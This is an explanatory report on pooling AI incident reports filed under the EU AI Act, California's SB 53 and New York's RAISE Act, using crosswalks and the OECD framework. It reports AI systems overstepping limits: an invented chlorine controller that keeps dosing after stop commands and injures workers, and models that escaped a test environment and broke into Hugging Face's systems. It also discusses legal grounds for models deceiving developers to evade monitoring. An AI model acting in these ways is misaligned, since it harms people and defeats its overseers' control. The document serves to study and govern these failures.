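# Coding AI incident reports from different laws into shared categories

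## Why reports filed under different laws cannot simply be added together

An AI incident report is an account of something that went wrong with an artificial intelligence system, sent by a company or a member of the public to an outside body with some responsibility for oversight. Several laws now require AI developers to file such reports, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025). A *regime* is one of these laws together with the authority that receives the reports. Any one authority will receive only a few reports, so regulators and researchers who want to know how AI systems tend to fail have good reason to pool them. But each regime has its own vocabulary, so the same event is described differently in each.

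In this invented example, a company sells water utilities a control system that runs on the company's own frontier model, a general-purpose model trained with more computing power than a limit set in the law. On 3 March, the system starts releasing too much chlorine at a treatment plant in Europe. On 4 March, the operators notice and order it to stop, but it continues, and two workers breathe the gas and go to hospital. Engineers replace the software on 5 March. The company reports the accident to a European authority and to the California Office of Emergency Services.

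| | Report under the EU AI Act | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Legal ground | Serious harm to a person's health | Loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury |
| Date | Start 3 March, end 5 March, detection 4 March | 4 March |
| System | Number in the EU database, software version | No field |
| Account | Separate answers on what went wrong and on the likely cause | One short, plain statement |
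| Internal use of the model | No field | No |

The two reports describe the same facts, but their entries differ in every row. Both include 4 March, but it is the day of detection in one and the day of the incident in the other. The European entries follow the Commission's draft template as described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The Californian entries follow the four items listed in the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack. Adding the two authorities' totals would count the plant's single incident twice.

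### Why pool the reports at all

Few reports have been filed so far. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had filed a report with the EU's AI Office on only one of three known events involving its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It had reported a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, but not its agents' activity at RubyGems, an online software registry, or on a German-language website that agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's schedule, California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

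Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 exists largely to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that people can dismiss a single strange event as an edge case, whereas a body of reports can show which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events rarely cause harm. Reports can reveal these patterns only if the same kind of failure has the same label wherever it was reported.

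AI incident reports were hard to combine even before these laws existed. In March 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined five public databases of AI incidents, vulnerabilities and lawsuits. The three that collected incidents from public sources had each built their own classification. According to CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, their conflicting definitions made comparable research difficult. Those databases depended mainly on volunteers, who could in principle have agreed on a common list, whereas a developer reporting under a statute has to use the statute's terms.

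### Three layers of difference

Reporting laws differ in which events they cover, which questions reporters must answer, and which answers the form accepts. Treating these differences separately is useful because recoding can help with the questions and answers but cannot add events that were never reported.

The events in each collection depend on the law's *reporting threshold*, the legal test that decides whether a developer must report. In July 2026, during an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the event reportable under the AI Act, and OpenAI did notify the EU. California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't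 cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The European collection therefore holds a report on the most prominent AI safety incident of that summer, but OpenAI had no obligation to file one in California. Recoding California's reports, however carefully, cannot add an event that was not reported there.

The laws differ partly in whom they cover. A European report could cover a hospital's small diagnostic program that injures a patient, but SB 53 applies only to frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which does not cover US law, reports no counterpart to SB 53's trigger terms or its computing-power limit in any of the instruments it compares.

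The EU's "serious incident" is mainly a harm that has already happened. Most of the grounds for a "critical safety incident", the Californian term that New York has adopted, also require harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies only one Californian ground that doesn't require confirmed harm, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The paper also describes a class of events that the harm requirement excludes. A developer may see its model help someone with a chemical or biological weapon, or find that a thief has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and never learn whether anybody was hurt, because any harm would occur outside the developer's systems.

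The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses the word *hazard* for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. Whether the law should require reports of hazards is disputed. The *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better and that overly broad duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending the mandatory regimes to near misses. Voluntary sharing may well serve the companies' engineers, but leaving near misses out of the mandatory regimes biases their pooled data, because the missing events are not a random sample. If events enter the pool mainly after harm, nobody can use it to work out what share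 of control failures end in harm, since most of the failures that ended well are absent.

Reporting thresholds also change over time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or to a billion dollars in damage, and the amended act replaced this with California's definition. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the legislature agrees, California's count could rise the next year without any change in how models behave. Reporting practice can also change while a law's text stays the same. Euractiv notes that the AI Act leaves it somewhat unclear how severe an event must be, and that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. A pooled dataset can at least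 list each law's threshold, and the dates it applied, next to the counts.

The layer of questions is the *schema*, the list of fields in a report and the form each answer takes. California's schema has four fields, including a date and a short statement. The EU template splits the date into three. Recoding can help at this layer. A shared schema might contain a field for the day on which harm occurred, and a coder could fill it for both chlorine reports, using the date field in the Californian one and the narrative in the European one. But the European report has no field for internal use of the model, so unless the narrative gives the answer, the accurate entry is "not asked". If the coder invents an answer by writing "no", a later reader who counts the incidents that arose from internal use will get a figure that is too low.

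A *code list* is the fixed set of answers that one field accepts, such as "known", "estimated" and "unknown" for the reliability of a date. A code list with defined categories and stated relations between them is a *taxonomy*. For example, "burn" and "poisoning" might both sit under "physical injury", which sits under "harm to people". Sidhu and colleagues observe that taxonomies of AI incidents come in two main families, those that sort events by why they happened and those that sort them by what harm they did. The legal grounds in the chlorine case don't fit neatly into either family. One ground, "serious harm to a person's health", covers only a harm, while another, "loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury", combines a cause with a harm. Shared categories therefore need separate fields for cause and harm, because a single field would lose some of this information.

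Sidhu and colleagues also argue that having different taxonomies is less of a problem than having different definitions. A legal definition determines who must report what, so two conflicting definitions cause friction until somebody reconciles them. Two taxonomies may be useful for different questions, and one database can use both. This matches the distinction drawn here between code lists, which analysts can add to a set of reports at any time, and reporting thresholds, which only a legislature or regulator can change.

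### From two reports to one record

Reports from every regime go into a shared schema called the *common record*. Coders convert each report using a *crosswalk*, a written table of rules that match each field and code of one schema to those of another. Under one row of a crosswalk for SB 53, for example, a coder might enter "loss of control" under cause and "death or physical injury" under harm when the legal ground is loss of control causing death or bodily injury. Because the rules are written down, two coders who follow the same table should reach the same result, and a critic can see which rule produced a doubtful code.

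The *source text*, the reporter's own unedited words, appears beside the codes. In the chlorine case, it might be "The controller continued dosing after two stop commands." A coder who has only the code "loss of control" cannot tell whether the system ignored a command, never received it, or had locked the operators out. The source text lets the coder at least rule out a single missed signal and see what to ask the company next.

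### Coarse and fine categories

Coarse categories, which cover many kinds of event, make it easy to group reports, since almost any injury fits under "harm to people". They also hide differences that an analyst may care about. Sidhu and colleagues list several open problems, including whether a taxonomy can give every incident exactly one place without becoming too coarse to be informative.

Fine categories can be merged into a coarse one without rereading the reports, but splitting a coarse category usually means going back to the original texts. Suppose that one authority codes deaths and injuries separately and has 9 reports of deaths and 31 of injuries. A second authority follows the wording of the AI Act, which puts death and serious harm to health under one heading, and has 25 reports there. Pooled under "death or injury", the two make 65 reports, and that total is sound as long as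 no event appears twice. The codes show only that between 9 and 34 of these reports involve a death. To find the exact number, someone would have to read the second authority's 25 original reports, assuming they still exist and mention the outcome.

Joining turns several fine codes into the same coarse code, so the original fine code cannot be recovered from the coarse code alone. It is therefore better to store each report at the finest level that its contents support without guessing, and to join the codes later, when somebody needs a total.

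Some legal categories overlap without either containing the other. On an ordinary reading, a broken finger is a "bodily injury" but hardly "serious harm to a person's health", while a severe psychiatric illness is serious harm to health but arguably not a bodily injury. A crosswalk that treats the two categories as equivalent will be right for most reports but wrong for those that fit only one category, where legal disputes tend to arise.

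A category can become coarse as technology changes, even if its definition stays the same. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and drawn up before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If it were used now, most incidents would fall under "other". Revising the taxonomy would fix this, but new reports would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years unless someone also recoded the old reports from their source texts.

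### The test of preserved meaning

This suggests testing any scheme of shared categories by whether a reader who has only the recoded record can still tell what the original report contained and why the law required it. The rest of this account uses that test.

Suppose a coder enters both chlorine reports as "physical injury, water supply, March". Readers learn that people were hurt and roughly where and when, but the record does poorly on the first half of the test because it omits the ignored stop command. For California, it fails the second half completely because it also omits the model's escape from its operators' control. The company had to report the accident because of that escape, and an injury alone would not have made it reportable there under this ground.

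A better record has separate fields for the regime and the legal ground, both in the statute's wording, and codes cause and harm separately. It labels anything the form did not ask about as "not asked" and includes the source text. The two reports also share an event number, so the accident at the plant counts once in the total while both legal grounds remain visible.

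## What each law makes reportable and what its form asks

The first step in building a crosswalk is to list, for each law, the events that developers must report and the fields on the reporting form. The list has to come from the legal texts and official forms, because summaries go out of date. For example, many accounts of New York's RAISE Act still describe a version that the legislature replaced in March 2026. The EU needs two entries because it has two separate channels for reporting serious incidents, though both use the same definition.

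### One European definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- (a) a death or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) serious disruption to how critical infrastructure is managed or run, if it cannot be reversed
- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
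- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If a diagnostic program misreads a scan and a doctor then prescribes the wrong drug, the program has indirectly harmed the patient, even though a human made the last decision. A program that administers the wrong dose by itself falls under the same ground, so the common record needs a separate field for how directly the system caused the harm.

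Ground (c), infringement of fundamental rights, differs from the others because it requires a legal conclusion, not just recognising an event such as a death or a warehouse fire in a narrative. For example, if a recruitment program ranks women below men with the same qualifications, the provider may have to report a breach of equal-treatment law even though nobody was injured. Ground (c) also has no severity test, so a single rejected applicant could be enough unless official guidance sets a higher threshold. Neither California nor New York has a corresponding ground, so a crosswalk should leave those cells empty rather than fill them with the nearest match.

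### Reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Incident reports can therefore be compulsory in Europe, but not in either state, for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

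Under Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and lists no fields. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can sign to show that they comply, supplies both. For providers that have not signed, the only time limit is "without undue delay".

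Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter lists what signatories report. They give the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, their own response, and any recommendations for the authorities. They also provide a root-cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. Finally, they report any pattern from their monitoring that seems connected with the incident, which can include data on near misses. Hazards such as these can therefore enter the European collection only as part of a report on an incident that met the threshold.

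The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. They must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident that takes three months to resolve could therefore produce a first report, three updates and a final report, which would be counted as five incidents unless a coder links them.

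The five-day category doesn't fit the definition well. It includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, but neither event has to cause any of the four harms, at least not visibly. Signatories could disagree in good faith about whether to report a theft of weights with no known victim. If such a report arrives, the coder should enter the theft under cause and "none reported" under harm, rather than pick one of the four harms because the definition seems to require one.

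The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to keep the report vague. Most items in the Code call for a description rather than a choice from a code list, so the source text will contain much of the information.

It is less clear whether Article 55 covers a model that a company uses only in-house. Recital 115, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, mentions serious incidents that result from the development of a model as well as from its use. But Article 2(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that this exemption covers an internal test. Herbosch warns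 that future incidents may not be reportable even though the Hugging Face break-in was.

### Reports about high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market. Some of these systems have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

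The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

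The form for these reports is still provisional. The European Commission presented the guidance and reporting template as drafts on 26 September 2025, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the first aim of the reporting duty is to enable authorities to identify harmful patterns early. Comments closed on 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins anticipated that a final version would apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

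The European column in the chlorine example follows this draft template. Each crosswalk row that relies on it should cite the draft by date, because the final version may add or rename fields.

Article 73 limits the reporting duty for some incidents that other EU laws cover. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the duty to ground (c), infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports injuries to patients under the medical-device rules instead. Article 73(9) sets a similar limit for providers of Annex III systems who already have an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. Article 73 reports will therefore include few of the injuries that AI devices cause to patients, so a dataset meant to cover such injuries must also use the device regulators' reports.

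The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed who receives some reports. It gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's member state.

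Critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions. If the chlorine controller counts as high-risk, the company would report the accident to a national authority under Article 73. As the provider of the underlying model, it might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The accident could then produce two European reports in addition to the Californian one, and all three would need the same event number.

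### Whether the Digital Omnibus delayed Article 73

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These fixed dates replaced an earlier proposal that tied the delay to the Commission's assessment of readiness (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

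On its face, the delay does not affect Article 73, because it covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Chapter IX follows the Act's general start date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as applicable from the same day to most product-related systems and describes it as brought forward. The original Act had set 2 August 2027 for classifying these products as high-risk and for all corresponding obligations. The date changed because the Omnibus replaced that clause with one that mentions only the three sections of Chapter III.

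Two other provisions suggest the opposite. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it is doubtful whether any system has that legal status yet. Under the revised Article 111(2), when a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after those dates. Read literally, this exempts the provider of a system sold in October 2026 from all the high-risk duties, including Article 73. According to recital 39, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A provider could keep selling an unchanged 2027 design for years without having to report its failures, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

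The argument from Article 111(2) seems the strongest, because that provision covers the whole Regulation and makes no exception for incident reports. If it is right, Article 73 has applied to almost nobody since August 2026. But the Omnibus doesn't settle the matter, and a cautious provider may report anyway. Coders should mark Article 73 reports from before December 2027 as possibly voluntary. A low count in those years would be very weak evidence of how safe the systems are.

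The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which Article 73 does not apply. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Accidents with AI-controlled machines may therefore be reported under another law and on a different form. The delay does not affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

### California's four grounds

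The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains four grounds on which an event is a critical safety incident:

- (1) unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- (2) harm that follows when a catastrophic risk materialises
- (3) death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control of a frontier model
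- (4) a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased

Ground (2) depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Losses in share value do not count as property damage.

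Ground (2) does not make clear how much harm it requires. On one reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the damage passes the 50-person or billion-dollar mark. On another, the risk has to be catastrophic beforehand, but any harm that results from it is enough, so an attack with a model-designed pathogen that injured six people would qualify. The first reading seems more natural, but the second would give the state an earlier warning. In a crosswalk, the coder does not have to choose between them and can record the number of victims in one field and the developer's own reasons in another.

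The Californian and European thresholds for property damage are far apart. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that costs a company 200 million dollars falls well below California's threshold of a billion dollars, so on the first reading it would not be reportable there. In Europe, the same loss might well count as serious harm to property under ground (d).

Only ground (4) doesn't require harm, but its conditions are narrow. A developer need not report a model that disables its monitoring in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If the model does so during ordinary coding work, the developer has to judge whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two developers could judge the same behaviour differently, and the state would have no record from the one that judged the risk to be low.

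SB 53 has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower protections. This definition applies to foundation models generally, and its first ground includes property damage as well as death and injury. It helps determine which employees are protected but does not add to what developers must report. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce yearly figures on these employees' reports. The incident figures start on the same date, and readers should not add the two sets together.

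### California's deadlines and form

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the Office, so the Office's records may lack the most urgent incidents unless the developer also files an ordinary report.

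The reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The reasons are the most useful item for coding because they should show which ground the developer relied on, although the statute does not require the developer to cite it by number. The list does not include the model's name, the victims or the cause. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for developers and members of the public but does not list the portal's questions. The portal may well have further fields, such as contact details, but for now a crosswalk can rely only on the four items that the statute requires.

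In California, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to, whereas signatories of the European Code must submit a final report. Some Californian records may therefore stay as they were on day 15, with the cause still unknown. The Office also accepts reports from the public and encourages voluntary ones about foundation models below the computing limit. It must review frontier developers' reports and may review those from the public. The common record needs a field for who filed each report and whether the law required it.

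*Large frontier developers*, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries arrive through the same portal as incident reports, but they may describe hazards that never became incidents, so coding them as incidents would inflate the count.

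In May 2026, Counsel Stack's copy of the codified reporting section still had the September 2025 wording. New California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January, so the start of 2027 is the time to check it again. By then, the California Department of Technology must also complete its first yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models. The department can only recommend changes, and its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could lead to a change in who must report but not in what they must report.

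### New York's amended text

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Readers can quickly recognise a summary of the superseded text by its penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the December version allowed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these limits to 1 million and 3 million. It also stopped defining large developers by computing power and adopted California's revenue test.

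New York's four grounds match California's word for word. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also the same, apart from details such as "fifty" for "50". Both laws require a report to contain the same four items. A crosswalk can therefore map each New York ground directly to its Californian counterpart. No other pair of these laws has exactly matching definitions.

The reports may still differ, because New York gives developers much less time. They have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. New York also has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, wherever the accident happens. The European accident in the chlorine example could therefore qualify if the developer also offers its model in New York. If the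 company understood the essential facts on 4 March, it would have to report to New York by 7 March and to California by 19 March.

Investigators have twelve days between those dates. The first report might give the cause as unknown, while the second might identify a software fault. A coder who saw only the New York report would record a different cause for the same accident, even though both forms have the same fields. The common record should therefore include the filing date, so that analysts can compare reports made at a similar stage.

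New York's form may also come to ask for more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts the broad rule-making power of the state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new oversight office, with the absence of such a power in California. The office may consider additional requirements, including one for information from after an incident. If it adopts that requirement, the New York and California schemas will no longer match, even if the definitions still do.

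Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. Smaller developers may therefore be under-represented in the reports.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It should have its own row in the crosswalk, checked against the law's text.

### Who may see the reports

Reports from several regimes can be pooled only if someone can lawfully hold them all, and all of these laws restrict access. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not mention other states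 or foreign governments.

New York's reports are likewise exempt from public disclosure, both at the oversight office and after it has passed them on. But the office may choose to send them to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include the Californian authorities or the European Commission. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may exchange it with regulators outside the EU only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Judging by these texts, New York could share full reports with the others most easily, while California might have to change its law before it could send its reports to the EU.

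Outsiders will see even less, because California's yearly report to the legislature will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, as will New York's, which starts on 1 January 2028. In the EU, Articles 55 and 73 require no yearly summary. A crosswalk needs individual reports, so if California publishes only the number of critical safety incidents, nobody outside the government will be able to tell how many involved a loss of control. Publishing totals by legal ground would help, as would applying shared categories to the reports before adding them up. But in a year with very few reports, even a breakdown by ground might reveal which company was involved. Both states must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

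### When a federal report can replace a state one

Both states let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by complying with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document. The state authority may designate a document only if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer must declare that it intends to follow the federal requirements, and if it then breaks them, it also violates the state act.

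New York requires a developer that reports incidents through a federal process to send the state copies of those reports at the same time, but California does not. Suppose developers file 12 reports a year in California, and the developers who file 8 of them switch to a federal process. California would then receive only 4 reports a year, and a reader could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. The number of reports in New York would not fall, but the copies would follow the federal schema.

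That schema might lack some of the state's fields. New York's equivalence test refers only to the subdivision with the duty to report and its deadlines. The four required items are in a different subdivision, so the state could accept a federal form that does not mention internal use. California's test refers to the whole section, including the four items.

If the federal government sets up a reporting process, that process will affect the state collections through these clauses. The federal government may also try to override the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Because of the contract exception, developers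 may never report some incidents in government work to the state.

### The four channels compared

The Article 55 column is for providers that have signed the Code of Practice, and the fields in the Article 73 column come from the draft template.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems | Frontier models | Frontier models with a link to the state |
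| Trigger | Four harms; the Code also has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Four harms | Four grounds | The same four grounds |
| Near misses | Only as data attached to an incident | No | Only a model's deception of its developer | As in California |
| Internal use | Coverage unclear; no item in the Code's list | No field | Required item | Required item |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
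| Structured fields | Start and end dates, model | Three dates, database number, software version | Date, internal use | Date, internal use |
| Free text | Harm, chain of events, response, root cause | What went wrong, likely cause | Reasons it qualifies, short statement | Reasons it qualifies, short statement |
| May go to | National authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | The Commission; foreign regulators under the same arrangements | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities |
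| Yearly summary | None required | None required | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Federal substitute | Not applicable | Not applicable | Possible, with no copy to the state | Possible, with a copy to the state |

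## The OECD common reporting framework as the shared record

Reports from these four channels need a single target schema, and the common reporting framework that the OECD published in February 2025 is an obvious candidate. It has 29 fields, which the OECD calls criteria, and anyone can use it to describe an incident with any kind of AI system. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents it as a global benchmark that complements national reporting rules without replacing them.

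### How the OECD arrived at 29 criteria

The OECD took its candidates from four resources:

- the OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, a 2022 scheme that helps policymakers describe AI applications (37 criteria)
- the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms (70 and 18 criteria in its two taxonomies)
- the OECD Global Portal on Product Recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions (16 criteria)
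- the OECD AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from the news (27 criteria)

These figures add up to 168, but Perset and colleagues count 88 candidate criteria, presumably after merging those that overlap. They kept 10 because at least three of the four resources contained them. These *recurrent* criteria include the country and the affected stakeholders. Another 19 *complementary* criteria cover important details that the recurrent ones miss, such as who submitted the report. Perset and colleagues therefore chose about two-thirds of the framework's criteria by judgement rather than by how many resources contained them. Feedback from policymakers and AI experts also shaped the selection, according to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

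| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Criteria kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title; description; relation of the AI system to the incident; submitter; date of first known occurrence; country; supporting material; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity; harm type; quantification of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected stakeholders; impacts on human rights; associated AI principles |
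| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task; maximum autonomy level |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken; steps to reproduce; additional information |

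The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The submitter's details are mandatory even though they are classed as complementary, and the country is optional even though it is a recurrent criterion.

This selection rule suits a general form better than one for frontier developers. Three of the four resources belong to the OECD, so a criterion could qualify without any outside body having used it. None of the resources consists of developers' own accounts of how their models behaved, so a question that only a developer can answer, such as whether a model was still in training, was unlikely to appear in three of the four. The OECD also kept only 6 of the 30 candidate criteria about data, models and tasks.

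### What counts as an incident or a hazard

The framework uses definitions that the OECD published a year earlier. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health
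- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards, and a hazard can arise at any stage of a system's life, including design and training.

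The OECD wording resembles Article 3(49) of the AI Act because Perset and Aranda worked partly from the draft Act. An official of the European Commission also co-chaired the expert group behind the definitions. But the resemblance can mislead a coder, because the OECD requires a *serious* violation of rights for a "serious AI incident", while ground (c) of the EU definition does not require the violation to be serious. The unlawful rejection of a single job applicant could therefore be a serious incident in EU law and an ordinary incident on the OECD scale. The OECD also leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. A crosswalk should therefore base the OECD severity on the facts in the report, not on the name of the legal category.

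### The main code lists

The list of ways an AI system can relate to an incident has six named codes and "other". The first three codes in this table are direct links, and the next three are indirect.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary part |
| Failure to act | The system missed a problem that it should have handled |
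| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user trusted the system too much, or somebody misused it, perhaps maliciously |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law |
| Other | The submitter explains |

Submitters may choose several of these codes and add text to each.

The codes for severity are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other". A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

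For harm type, the choices are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and other. Submitters may again choose several.

The autonomy field accepts only one answer. The table gives the usual sense of each term.

| Code | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| No-action autonomy (human support) | The system takes no action itself |
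| Low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop) | A human approves each action |
| Medium-action autonomy (human-on-the-loop) | A human supervises and can intervene |
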